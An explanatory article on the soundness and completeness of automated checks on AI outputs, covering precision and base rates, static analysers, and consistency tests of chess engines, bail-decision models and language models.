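# Soundness and completeness in automated checks of AI outputs

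## The two ways a check can be wrong

An automated check examines an AI system's output and either passes it or flags it as wrong. Developers run such checks on generated code, citations, forecasts and answers to mathematics problems, mostly because there are too many outputs for people to read. A check can flag an output that is fine or pass one that is wrong, and a change that reduces one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

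Suppose that before the 2026 football World Cup a forecasting model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Nobody knew the right probabilities, and nobody knows them now, because the result shows who won but not how likely that was. But at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, because a team has to get out of its group to win the cup. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built a testing method for cases like this, which compares a model's answers with one another when nobody can compare them with the truth.

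If the second forecast rises to 55%, the two numbers no longer contradict each other, so the check passes them. But the check has missed a problem, because together the forecasts imply that Argentina would win the cup ten times in eleven if it got out of its group, which is not believable for any team.

### Counting the errors

Each output is either acceptable or bad, and the check either passes it or flags it. That gives four cases.

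| | The output is acceptable | The output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The check passes it** | correct pass | miss |
| **The check flags it** | false alarm | genuine flag |

A *sound* check raises no false alarms, so every flag is genuine. A *complete* check has no misses, so it flags every bad output. Either property is cheap on its own: a check that never flags anything is sound, and a check that flags everything is complete. Most real checks have neither property in full, and it takes a few proportions to describe how far off they are:

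- The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are bad before any check runs.
- *Recall* is the share of bad outputs that the check flags.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that the check flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are genuine.

A check with a low false-alarm rate can still have low precision, though people often confuse the two measures. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the check flags, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. Because there are usually a huge number of acceptable outputs, flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than correct flags, which may be very few.

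Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are bad, a base rate of 2%. Check A flags 60 outputs, all of them bad. Check B has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine flags | 60 | 180 |
| Misses | 140 | 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 490 |
| Correct passes | 9,800 | 9,310 |
| Recall | 30% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 5% |
| Precision | 100% | 27% |

Someone who acts on flags without reviewing them, for instance by deleting the flagged outputs, can rely on A. With B, nearly three in four deletions would be mistakes. B is the better check for someone who acts on passes. Of the 9,940 outputs that pass A, 140 (1.4%) are bad, not much better than the 2% before the check. Of the 9,330 that pass B, only 20 (about 0.2%) are bad.

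Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, hides this. A scores 98.6% and B scores 94.9%, but a check that passes everything scores 98%, which is higher than B. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) similarly notes that a model for predicting rare events can be 99% accurate without detecting any of them.

B's precision also depends on something its designer does not control. Suppose that only 10 of the 10,000 outputs are bad. B still catches 90% of them, which is 9, and still flags 5% of the rest, which is now about 500. Precision drops to just under 2%, although nothing about B has changed. (A, if its recall stayed at 30%, would raise 3 flags, all genuine.) With $p$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

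$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

The calculation is easier in odds. The odds that a flag is genuine equal the odds that an output is bad, multiplied by $r/f$. For B that ratio is 0.90/0.05, so a flag multiplies the odds that the output is bad by 18. If the odds started at 1 to 999, they are still only 18 to 999 after a flag. For half of its flags to be genuine at that base rate, B would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% instead of 5%.

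Axelsson (1999) studied this problem in intrusion detection systems, which search mostly innocent activity for attacks. He concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to detect attacks does, and that the rate would have to be around 1 in 100,000, which he thought might be unattainable.

The same arithmetic applies to checks on AI outputs. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers, gives a realistic base rate of a few per cent of references or less. At a base rate of 2%, only 4.0% of the references flagged by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were fabricated. By the odds formula, the model was only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a real one. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the fabrications, but less than 3% of the references they flagged were fabricated,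 so they must have flagged more than half of the real references too. At base rates of 1 to 2%, even the best tool in the comparison raised four or five false alarms for each fabrication it caught.

Those precision figures depend on the base rate, which is a guess here. The incident counts that *HALLMARK* draws on give the number of affected papers (53 of 4,841 at one large conference), and the share of affected references must be lower. But the tools' ranking by precision depends only on the ratio of recall to false-alarm rate, so it is the same at every base rate.

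### The same words with opposite meanings

Researchers use "sound" and "complete" in two opposite ways. In program verification, the field that tries to prove software free of errors, a sound analyser misses no bug but may raise many false alarms, and a complete analyser reports only real bugs. *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) equates soundness with a recall of 1 and completeness with a precision of 1. Fluri and colleagues swap the two words, so soundness means that every violation they find is a real bug. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) does the same, although it comes from program verification.

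Both usages come from logic, where a procedure is sound if it produces only true claims and complete if it produces every true claim of the relevant kind. They differ in the claim being made. A verifier reports that a program has no such error, which is false if it missed a bug, while a bug finder reports that an error exists, which is false if the bug isn't there.

Bertrand Meyer's *Communications of the ACM* article *Soundness and Completeness* gives the example of an analyser that looks for dead code, meaning parts of a program that can never run, and wrongly reports a live part as dead. If the analyser advises programmers on style, this is a false alarm that wastes a minute of someone's time. If it belongs to a compiler that deletes dead code, the compiler removes a working part of the program. A verification specialist would call the same error incompleteness in the style tool and unsoundness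 in the compiler.

Casting out nines, a check that schoolchildren once used for multiplication, is a simple example of the clash. The pupil adds up the digits of each factor until a single digit remains, multiplies those two digits, and reduces the product in the same way. The result should match the single digit obtained by reducing the answer. For 347 × 28 = 9,716, the factors reduce to 5 and 1, their product is 5, and the answer also reduces to 5. If the pupil writes 9,726 instead, the answer reduces to 6, which reveals the error. But if the pupil swaps two digits and writes 9,761, the answer still reduces to 5 and the error goes unnoticed. The check is sound in the sense defined above because a mismatch always proves an error, but it is incomplete because it misses some errors. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*,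 describes this behaviour and writes that it is "of course not a sound check", which is correct by the definition used in static analysis.

The term "false positive" is also ambiguous, because its meaning depends on which verdict counts as positive. Most people who hunt for bugs treat a warning as positive, so for them a false positive is a false alarm. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program grades a model's answers and the grades are used to train it, the positive verdict is "correct". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of that literature, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both define a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response, which is a missed error. Usage differs even within program analysis. *Soundness and Completeness Warnings in ESC/Java2*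 (Kiniry, Morkan and Denby, 2006) calls the errors that the tool overlooks false positives and its spurious warnings false negatives.

| Where the words occur | No false alarms | No misses | A false alarm | A miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency testing (Fluri and colleagues) | sound | complete | – | – |
| Program verification, usual sense | complete | sound | false positive | false negative |
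| Kiniry and colleagues on ESC/Java2 | complete | sound | false negative | false positive |
| Training rewards | – | – | false negative | false positive |

Precision and recall also depend on which verdict counts as positive, so quoting either number without naming that verdict can seriously mislead. If a flag is the positive verdict, check B has a precision of 27% and a recall of 90%. If a pass is the positive verdict, the same check on the same outputs has a precision of 99.8% (9,310 of its 9,330 passes are correct) and a recall of 95%. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the first makes the problem of the 490 false alarms clear. From here on, "sound" means free of false alarms and "complete" means free of misses, whichever field the evidence comes from.

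### Why a check has to err on one side

An automated check of program behaviour cannot, in general, be both sound and complete. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an if-statement, which are easy to check.

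The argument is short enough to give for one property, division by zero:

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists, which answers correctly for every program whether running it ever divides by zero.
2. Take any program P and any input. Write a new program that first runs P on that input, with P's own divisions guarded so that they cannot fail, and then divides 1 by 0.
3. The new program divides by zero exactly when P finishes. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether P finishes.
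4. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can decide this for every program and input (the halting problem), so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The theorem is about all programs at once, so an algorithm can still give correct answers for many particular programs, and for whole families of them if the family is narrow enough. A check can also run without a time limit. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* proves that its tool has a kind of soundness (every bug report is valid) and a kind of completeness (the tool eventually finds any given bug). But while the tool is still running, the lack of a report doesn't show that a program has no bugs. A tool that has to answer for every program within a fixed time will sometimes be unable to determine the answer, and its designers must decide what it does then.

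Astrée, a French analyser for the C code in control systems such as those of aircraft, is designed to raise an alarm whenever it cannot rule out a run-time error of the kinds it covers. For each variable, it computes a range that is certain to contain every value the variable can take. If it can establish only that a divisor lies between −3 and 3, it warns of a division by zero, even if the program never lets the divisor reach 0. Because the ranges may be too wide but never too narrow, Astrée finds every such error but can also raise false alarms.

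The number of false alarms from a check without misses depends on the effort that goes into the ranges. Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, started from an analyser that gave 1,200 false alarms on a program of 132,000 lines. To refine it, they used a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so practically every alarm had to be false. They traced a sample of alarms back to the cause, repaired the analysis there, and ran it again. One repair often removed dozens of alarms. They ended with 11 alarms on the large program, and 3 on some versions of it. This shows that a check without misses can raise few false alarms, at least on programs that suit it. The programs all belonged to one family, largely machine-generated, with no recursion and no dynamic memory allocation, so the result doesn't show that the same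 is possible for ordinary code.

The extended static checkers ESC/Java and ESC/Java2 often give no warning where Astrée would raise an alarm. *Extended Static Checking for Java* (Flanagan, Leino and colleagues, 2002) describes ESC/Java, which uses an automatic theorem prover to look for common programming errors. Its designers deliberately let it miss some errors. It ignores arithmetic overflow, where a sum grows too large for the machine to store, because accounting for it produced many spurious warnings. It follows each loop for a fixed number of rounds, by default one and a half (the half is one more test of the loop's condition), and assumes that nothing goes wrong afterwards. ESC/Java2, the successor that Kiniry and colleagues worked on, gives no warning about a routine if the prover runs out of time before finding a problem.

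Flanagan and colleagues tested the loop shortcut on one part of their own software. Following two full rounds took 20% longer and produced only one new warning of any plausible interest. Five rounds doubled the running time and added only spurious warnings. The test covered one code base and could not reveal errors that appear only in the hundredth round, but it makes the default look sensible. ESC/Java is not sound either, in the sense used here, because it examines one routine at a time and so warns about situations that the rest of the program rules out. Its designers thought that insisting on either ideal was a mistake, and that a checker succeeds if the errors it finds are worth the effort of running it and reading its output.

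Meyer disagrees about the priority. He holds that missed errors do more harm than false alarms, so a tool should accept false alarms before it accepts missed errors. But he also reports a rule well known among people who work with such tools, that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because users who get a flood of irrelevant warnings stop reading them. The two positions are fairly close, since the right balance depends on the software being checked. In flight-control software, one overlooked error can bring down an aircraft, so it may be worth spending several person-years reviewing alarms, which is about what Blanchet and colleagues estimate a 5% false-alarm rate would require. A programmer looking for everyday mistakes doesn't have that much time to review alarms.

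### When there is no right answer to compare with

Rice's theorem applies directly when the AI output is a program, but it is irrelevant to most other outputs. No theorem prevents a computer from deciding whether a probability, a chess evaluation or a summary is right if somebody supplies the right answer, but often nobody can supply it.

In some cases the right answer exists but nobody can determine it. Fluri and colleagues studied forecasts of events that had not happened yet, and chess engines that play better than any human, which means no human can say what the correct evaluation of a position is. They also studied bail decisions, where some of the evidence never exists, because nobody learns whether a suspect kept in jail would have offended again. A sound check is still possible. If correct answers always obey a rule, such as the one about Argentina, then breaking it proves that there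 is an error, even if we can't tell where. But the only way to guarantee a complete check is to flag everything, and nobody can count the errors a check misses. We could calculate recall for checks A and B only because the example stipulated that 200 outputs were bad.

Other checks may have no single right answer. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, check whether a language model has followed its instructions, which they split into two groups. A few lines of code can check whether a paragraph contains a given keyword. For questions on which readers differ, such as whether a sentence has a positive tone, they use another language model and accept that its verdict is relative to that model. One reader may therefore consider a flag for the wrong tone a false alarm while another considers it correct.

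Even in mathematics, where answer keys exist, someone has to decide what counts as a bad response. Gupta and Joshi measure errors against the reward that the training designer intends, which is usually a reward for the right final answer. A check is then right to pass a response that reaches the right number through faulty steps, but if the designer wants valid reasoning, the check has missed a bad response.

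## Writing rules that must always hold

The check on the Argentina forecasts is one case of a general method that Fluri and colleagues set out. Whoever writes the check looks for a relation P, which anybody can verify by looking at the inputs, and a relation Q, which the true answers must satisfy whenever P holds. With $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for their true answers, the rule is

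$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

The check gives the model a group of inputs for which P holds and flags the group if the model's outputs break Q. In the football case, P is that the first event (winning the cup) cannot happen without the second (surviving the group stage), and Q is that the model gives the first event a probability no higher than the second's. The check works without anyone knowing the true answers, as long as they exist. Software testers have used this method, called *metamorphic testing*, since at least 1998 on programs whose correct output is hard to work out.

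### What a breach proves

Write $f(x_i)$ for the model's output on input $x_i$. The proof that a breach means an error has four steps:

1. P holds for the inputs, so Q holds for the true answers, whatever they are.
2. Suppose that every output is correct, so that $f(x_i) = y_i$ for each $i$.
3. Then the outputs are the true answers, and Q holds for the outputs too.
4. But the outputs break Q. So the supposition is false, and at least one output is wrong.

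We can't tell from this argument which output is wrong. The forecasts for Argentina were 50% and 40%. If the true probabilities were 20% and 40%, only the first forecast was wrong. If they were 50% and 80%, only the second was, and if they were 15% and 85%, both were. So the check is sound for the pair but not for each forecast, and someone who deletes both after a flag may be deleting a good one.

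The size of the breach sets a minimum for the size of the error. Suppose the first output exceeds the second by $d$ when it should be no higher. The true answers have no such gap, so the two errors add up to at least $d$, and at least one of them is $d/2$ or more. For Argentina the gap is 10 percentage points, so at least one of the forecasts is off by 5 points or more. The same bound applies to two numbers that should be equal. If two yes-or-no answers should agree but don't, exactly one is wrong.

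Counting errors takes more care, because one wrong output can cause several breaches. If $k$ groups break their rules and no input appears in more than one group, at least $k$ outputs are wrong, since each group contains a wrong output and no two groups share an output.

Counting one error per breach fails when groups share inputs. Suppose a chess engine scores the same position in eight orientations that should all get the same score. If seven scores agree and the eighth differs, seven pairs break the rule, but they all contain the eighth score, which may be the only wrong one. Counting only pairs with no board in common can give too few errors. If all eight scores differ, at least seven are wrong, because at most one can be right, but eight boards make only four such pairs. There are always at least as many errors as the smallest number of outputs that would have to change to remove every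 breach, because correcting all the wrong outputs would remove every breach.

### Kinds of rule, and their exceptions

Most rules of this sort belong to one of four kinds.

| Kind | The inputs (P) | The true answers (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | A chess position without pawns or castling, and the same position with the board rotated | They are equal |
| Negation | A chess position, and the same position with the colours swapped, both scored from White's side | They have the same size and opposite signs |
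| Monotonicity | The number of people who will have climbed Everest by 2028, and by 2032 | The later number is not lower |
| Ordering | Two defendants who differ only in that one has a worse criminal record | The decision on the worse record is not more lenient |

For yes-or-no questions, the negation rule is that a model can't say yes to two opposites. *ChaosBench-Logic* (2026), a benchmark on the logic of chaotic systems, counts it as a failure when a model calls the same system both random and deterministic.

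A rule is a hard constraint only if it has no exceptions, and exceptions are easy to overlook. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated an earlier study's tests of the engine Stockfish. One test relies on the rule that swapping a rook or a bishop for a queen never makes a player's position worse, because the queen has more moves. The rule fails in the Saavedra position, a famous endgame study, where White wins by promoting a pawn to a rook, but promoting to a queen would let Black force a draw by stalemate. A perfect engine would break the rule there, so the test would raise a false alarm.

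Sports records have a similar problem. One rule Fluri and colleagues use for forecasts is that the men's 100 metres world record cannot get slower over time. In 1989 the sport's governing body annulled Ben Johnson's 9.83 seconds because of doping, and the official record rose to 9.92. A forecaster who expected another annulment could reasonably predict a slower record for a later year.

The usual remedy is to narrow P until the exceptions fall outside it. Rotating a chessboard changes the value of a position if there are pawns, which move in only one direction, or if a player can still castle. Castling moves the king and rook together and is legal only from their home squares. Fluri and colleagues therefore generated positions with no pawns and no castling. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran similar tests on language models but were less strict. In 223 of their 500 rotated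 pairs and 349 of their 500 mirrored pairs, the original position allowed castling and the transformed one did not. They kept only pairs that Stockfish scored almost equally, so a large gap in a model's scores is still strong evidence of an error. But it isn't proof for the pairs that differ in castling, because the two positions don't have the same legal moves.

### Four rules for a chess engine

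Fluri and colleagues ran their largest experiment on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. In the main experiment it examined 400 nodes, roughly the positions it looks at while searching ahead, before giving a score. They tested four rules:

- *Forced moves.* If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the score.
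- *Board transformations.* Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling should not change the score.
- *Position mirroring.* Giving each player the other's position should not change the score of the player to move.
- *Recommended moves.* Playing the move that Leela considers best should not change the score.

For the board transformations, they generated 200,000 positions without pawns and with four pieces on each side, because such positions are rare in real games. For each of the other rules, they used 400,000 middle-game positions from games between strong players. Leela scores a position from the perspective of the player to move, so they reversed the sign of the score after a move before comparing. The table gives the share of positions in which the two scores differed by more than each threshold.

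| Rule | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

Leela is consistent most of the time, but in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%), a rotation or reflection moved the score by more than 0.5. Equivalent boards should have the same score, so at least one score in each pair is off by more than 0.25, a quarter of the distance between a draw and a win. Finding these errors takes no skill at chess, because even a beginner can see that the two boards are equivalent.

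The rows are hard to compare. For the board transformations, Fluri and colleagues applied seven symmetries to each position and recorded the largest difference, so each position had more chances to fail than it would under a single mirroring. The positions are also artificial, and Leela may be worse at boards that hardly ever occur in play. So the gap between 20.2% and 0.4% doesn't show that rotation causes failures fifty times as often as mirroring.

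The recommended-move rule holds only approximately. Suppose Leela scores a position at 0.4 for White, and White wins 80 half-moves later with both sides playing the recommended moves. White's score has to climb from 0.4 to 1, so it must change by an average of at least 0.0075 per half-move, even if every move was the best one. Only an engine that scored the position at 1 from the start could avoid this drift. Fluri and colleagues put the unavoidable drift at about $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of half-moves until the game ends, and don't count differences that small as failures. At that rate, the drift would reach 0.05 only within about 20 half-moves of the end. The drift can be uneven, though, so some of the 19.5% in the first column may be harmless. Jumps of more than 0.25 are much harder to explain this way.

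This rule also differs from the first three in that the recommended move is itself one of Leela's outputs. A breach can therefore mean either that one of the scores is wrong or that the move is bad. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it gave Black 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

Searching further ahead makes Leela more consistent, though slowly. With eight times as many nodes (3,200), the share of recommended moves that broke the rule fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

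### A wrong output is not always a fault in the program

Martin and colleagues investigated the causes of such breaches in Stockfish. The earlier study had let the engine look only 10 half-moves ahead, and they reproduced its inconsistencies under the same conditions. But the four strong players they interviewed all said that 10 was too shallow to be useful. On 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess, with the engine looking 20 half-moves ahead, breaches of one symmetry rule averaged 3.4% across a range of tolerances. They also searched much deeper on a sample of 200 realistic positions, and in every case there was a depth beyond which the two scores no longer broke the rule.

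Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines legal moves. Transforming the board changes this order, and therefore the lines the engine explores before it has to stop. When they altered the code so that both versions of a position used corresponding orders, most of the differences disappeared. They concluded that the behaviour was "not a bug, but a feature" of how chess engines search.

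The proof still holds. If two equivalent positions get different scores, at least one score is wrong, and anyone who relies on that score at that depth has been misled. But the proof only shows that an output is wrong, not that the program contains a mistake its developers could fix. Every breach matters to someone using the check to decide whether to trust a score, while a developer looking for bugs may find that nearly all the breaches come from one known limitation.

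### Bail decisions, and newer models

For bail decisions, the outcome is missing for everyone who stays in jail. Other judges' decisions aren't a good answer key either, because in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), pairs of judges with similar cases made the same decision only about 50 to 60% of the time.

An ordering rule avoids both problems. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and wrote ten variants of each, five with a worse criminal record and five with a better one. They changed one or two details in each variant, such as the number of earlier convictions or whether the charge was a felony, and kept the suspect's age and sex the same. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo whether each person should get bail.

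Whether the rule always holds depends on how the question is worded. Earlier work asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues avoided that question because the true risk might fall after some number of crimes, which would give the rule exceptions. But they considered it clearly unfair to release someone because of a worse record. The rule holds without exception only for people who accept that principle, though it is hard to think of a court that would reject it.

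With the model's randomness set to its minimum, its answers moved in the wrong direction for 78 of the 1,560 suspects, or 5%. Fluri and colleagues describe these as denials of bail that changed when the record got worse, but their detailed results also include better records that got a harsher answer, and most of the 78 involve the answer "undecided". Only three answers changed from "no" to "yes" on a worse record, and seven changed from "yes" to "no" on a better one. "Undecided" is a failure to answer rather than a wrong decision, so the experiment proves ten wrong decisions, not 78, assuming that no two of those suspects had identical descriptions. At a higher randomness setting, 21 answers moved in the wrong direction, two of them between "yes" and "no".

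These results are mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3.5-turbo dates from early 2023 and nobody seems to have published the same test on a recent model. They are also weak evidence about whether the decisions were right, because each description had only a few details and a model could apply a crude rule consistently.

The closest newer test is a chess study by Hu and colleagues, who tested six language models in late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for scores in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) before and after boards without pawns were rotated by 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model gave scores within 300 centipawns of each other for only 10.6% of the 500 pairs, although 300 centipawns is a generous tolerance, about the value of a knight. In many cases the models misread the board. They refused to score 1,367 rotated positions, against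 355 of the same positions before rotation, and 818 of the refusals after rotation included the false claim that one side had more than one king. Every position had exactly one king of each colour, so it is clear in these cases which output is wrong.

The refusals also show why a rule has to specify what happens when a model doesn't answer. The average gap between rotated pairs left out any pair that contained a refusal or a claim of forced checkmate. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average gap, 2,531 centipawns, based on 366 of the 500 pairs. DeepSeek's model had an average of 997, but based on only 32 pairs. Counting the consistent pairs out of all 500 avoids leaving any out, and by that measure DeepSeek's model was the worst of the six, with 1.6% consistent.

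Five of the six models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't describe the best current systems. But other invariance tests support the same conclusion. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), adding an irrelevant detail, such as unusually warm weather, to a story about a personal conflict reversed the models' moral verdict 8.1% of the time. Removing a sentence reversed it 7.9% of the time, but this is weaker evidence because a removed sentence could be relevant. One, for example, gave the narrator's height and weight in a story about body image.

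*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested language models that decide whether a rule has been broken. The models reported violations of a given rule less often when the prompt listed all 57 rules than when it listed only that one. The length of the list should make no difference unless the rules modify one another.

### Searching harder for breaches

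A developer who wants to catch more errors can loosen the rules or lower the thresholds, but either change risks more false alarms. Searching for inputs more likely to expose errors doesn't add that risk, because the proof holds for every group of inputs that satisfies P, whether someone chose them at random or searched for them.

The choice of inputs matters a lot, because nobody can test them all. One breach proves that a model is inconsistent, but proving that a neural network is consistent on every possible input usually takes far too much computation. If a model breaks a rule once in 100,000 positions, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no breach.

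Fluri and colleagues therefore tried a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates selective breeding. It starts with 1,000 random boards without pawns and measures how much Leela's score changes when each board is rotated 180 degrees. It selects boards with large changes, swaps pieces between pairs of them, makes small random changes such as moving one piece, and measures again. After at most 20 generations it starts over, until it has tried 50,000 boards. None of these steps adds a pawn or restores castling, so every board still satisfies P.

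They compared this with random sampling, using a stronger setting of Leela with 1,600 nodes. Random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of boards, and the genetic search found them in 0.09%, nine times as many. Two further runs of the search gave 0.2% and 0.08%. Since 0.01% of 50,000 is only about five boards, the exact multiple is unreliable, but the search found more large breaches in every run. It found fewer small ones, with differences above 0.05 in at most 8.9% of its boards, compared with 15.0% of the random boards. The algorithm selects for large differences, which is suitable if the aim is to find serious errors, but its results can't be used to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

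The genetic search needs only the model's outputs. Access to the model's internals can make the search much more efficient, as Fluri and colleagues showed with a classifier that predicts whether a legal case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The classifier reads a list of facts and gives each an attention weight. Under the invariance rule, rewording one fact without changing its meaning should not change the prediction.

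They took 500 cases and first reworded ten randomly chosen facts in each, writing three versions of every fact. The classifier was very consistent and changed its decision only in cases where its prediction had been close to 50%. Then they reworded only the fact with the largest weight. The decision flipped in half of the cases where the classifier had predicted no violation, and in 7% of those where it had predicted one. The rule and the classifier were the same in both tests. Someone who had run only the random test would have concluded that wording hardly affected the classifier's decisions.

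GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the new wordings, and Fluri and colleagues read them to check that the meaning hadn't changed, though they concede that they may have missed some that weren't equivalent. Any inconsistency flagged because of one of those would be a false alarm. A targeted search could also make false alarms more common, if it favours rewordings that change the model's answer because they change the facts. Rotating a chessboard avoids this risk because a program can verify P exactly.

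### Errors that break no rule

No amount of searching will catch a model whose wrong answers obey the rules. A useless engine that scores every chess position as 0 passes all four tests that Leela sometimes failed, and a model that denies bail to everybody satisfies the ordering rule. Less extreme cases are more worrying. An engine that undervalued bishops by the same amount on every board would score a great many positions wrongly, but rotating the board would not reveal it. In general, a set of outputs passes if the rules allow it to be the set of true answers, and they usually allow many such sets.

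Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are under the simplest invariance rule, that a model should give the same answer when asked the same question again. They asked Qwen and Llama language models trivia and science questions, compared each model's main answer with 15 further samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Repeating the question would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' errors.

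They also tested a detector that measures how much a model's repeated answers vary. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at telling inconsistent errors from correct answers, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This is almost true by definition, since the detector relies on variation and self-consistent errors have none. The models are from 2024, so the proportions may be different now, but the reason for the failure doesn't depend on the model.

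Rules that connect different questions can expose some of these errors. A model may give the same wrong date for a person's death every time and still contradict itself when asked what that person did the following year. Comparing different models can also help. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. If a question has a single right answer and two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, by the same four steps as before, but it may be the second model rather than the one under test.

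## Writing rules that should usually hold

A number and its negative have the same square, so a program that squares numbers should give the same result for 7 and −7. Terragni (2026) uses this rule to introduce metamorphic testing in *From Untestable to Testable*. The paper then gives a typical rule for language models, which is that paraphrasing a question should not change the answer.

The paraphrase rule resembles the negation rule, but it is a soft constraint, so a breach is only evidence of an error. The proof that a breach means an error applies only when a program can transform the input and compare the outputs exactly. A program can do this when it negates a number and checks whether two numbers are equal, but no program can reliably paraphrase text without changing its meaning or tell whether two answers in ordinary language are equivalent.

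### Three sources of false alarms

A reported breach proves an error only if the inputs are related as P requires, the true answers obey Q, and the outputs actually break Q. With language, any of these conditions can fail, and *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives examples of all three failures.

- *Generating the related input.* One rule is that a misspelling should not change the answer. But a misspelling can turn "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" A model that fails to answer the second question hasn't contradicted itself, since many people wouldn't understand it either.
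- *Comparing the outputs.* When someone asks for the relation between Charles I and Charles II, a model may answer "son" once and "successor" the next time. Both are right, but a comparison that expects a single correct answer reports a contradiction.
- *The rule itself.* Replacing a word with a synonym usually leaves the right answer alone. "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" are the same question. But if the task is to score how positive a film review is, "The movie was superb" may deserve a higher score than "The movie was great".

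The generating step can also change the input too little. Some rules require the model's answer to change, for instance after a program replaces a word with its opposite. If the rewrite leaves the meaning intact, the model is right to repeat its answer, and the check raises a false alarm.

It isn't always clear whether the rule or the generator is at fault. The "superb" case is an exception to the rule if "superb" is a fair synonym for "great", and a generating error otherwise. A developer can fix a generating error with a better list of synonyms, but the only remedy for a faulty rule is to stop using it for sentiment.

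### Half a million tests

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers for rules of this sort, found 191 rules in 44 of the papers, and programmed 36 of the rules. They applied these to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring the sentiment of a text, and naming the relation between two things mentioned in a text. For each task they drew 1,000 examples from a standard dataset. Ordinary code made the simple changes to the examples, such as adding a random sentence, and Hermes 2, an open language model, made the harder ones, such as paraphrases.

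Cho and colleagues ran the tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 561,267 test groups in all. Each group is an original input with its changed version or versions. On average, the outputs broke the rule in 18% of groups. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%). Rates varied far more across rules, from almost zero to 80%, than across models. Under the rule with the 80% rate, swapping two things whose relation has a direction, such as parent and child, should make the model reverse the relation. Cho and colleagues list this rule among those with few false alarms, although such a high rate looks suspicious.

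To check how many breaches were genuine, the researchers sampled three from each combination of model, task and rule, and split the reading among themselves. The results section gives the total as 967, but the introduction gives it as 937. On average, 62% were genuine, a figure the researchers call the true positive rate, although it is precision.

That average weights every rule equally, whether it has a handful of breaches or thousands, so the precision over all the breaches could be higher or lower than 62%. The average also hides a large spread. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the software behind the study, reports that the share of false alarms runs from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and the task. A developer who reads a few dozen breaches of each rule and drops the worst rules could do much better than the average.

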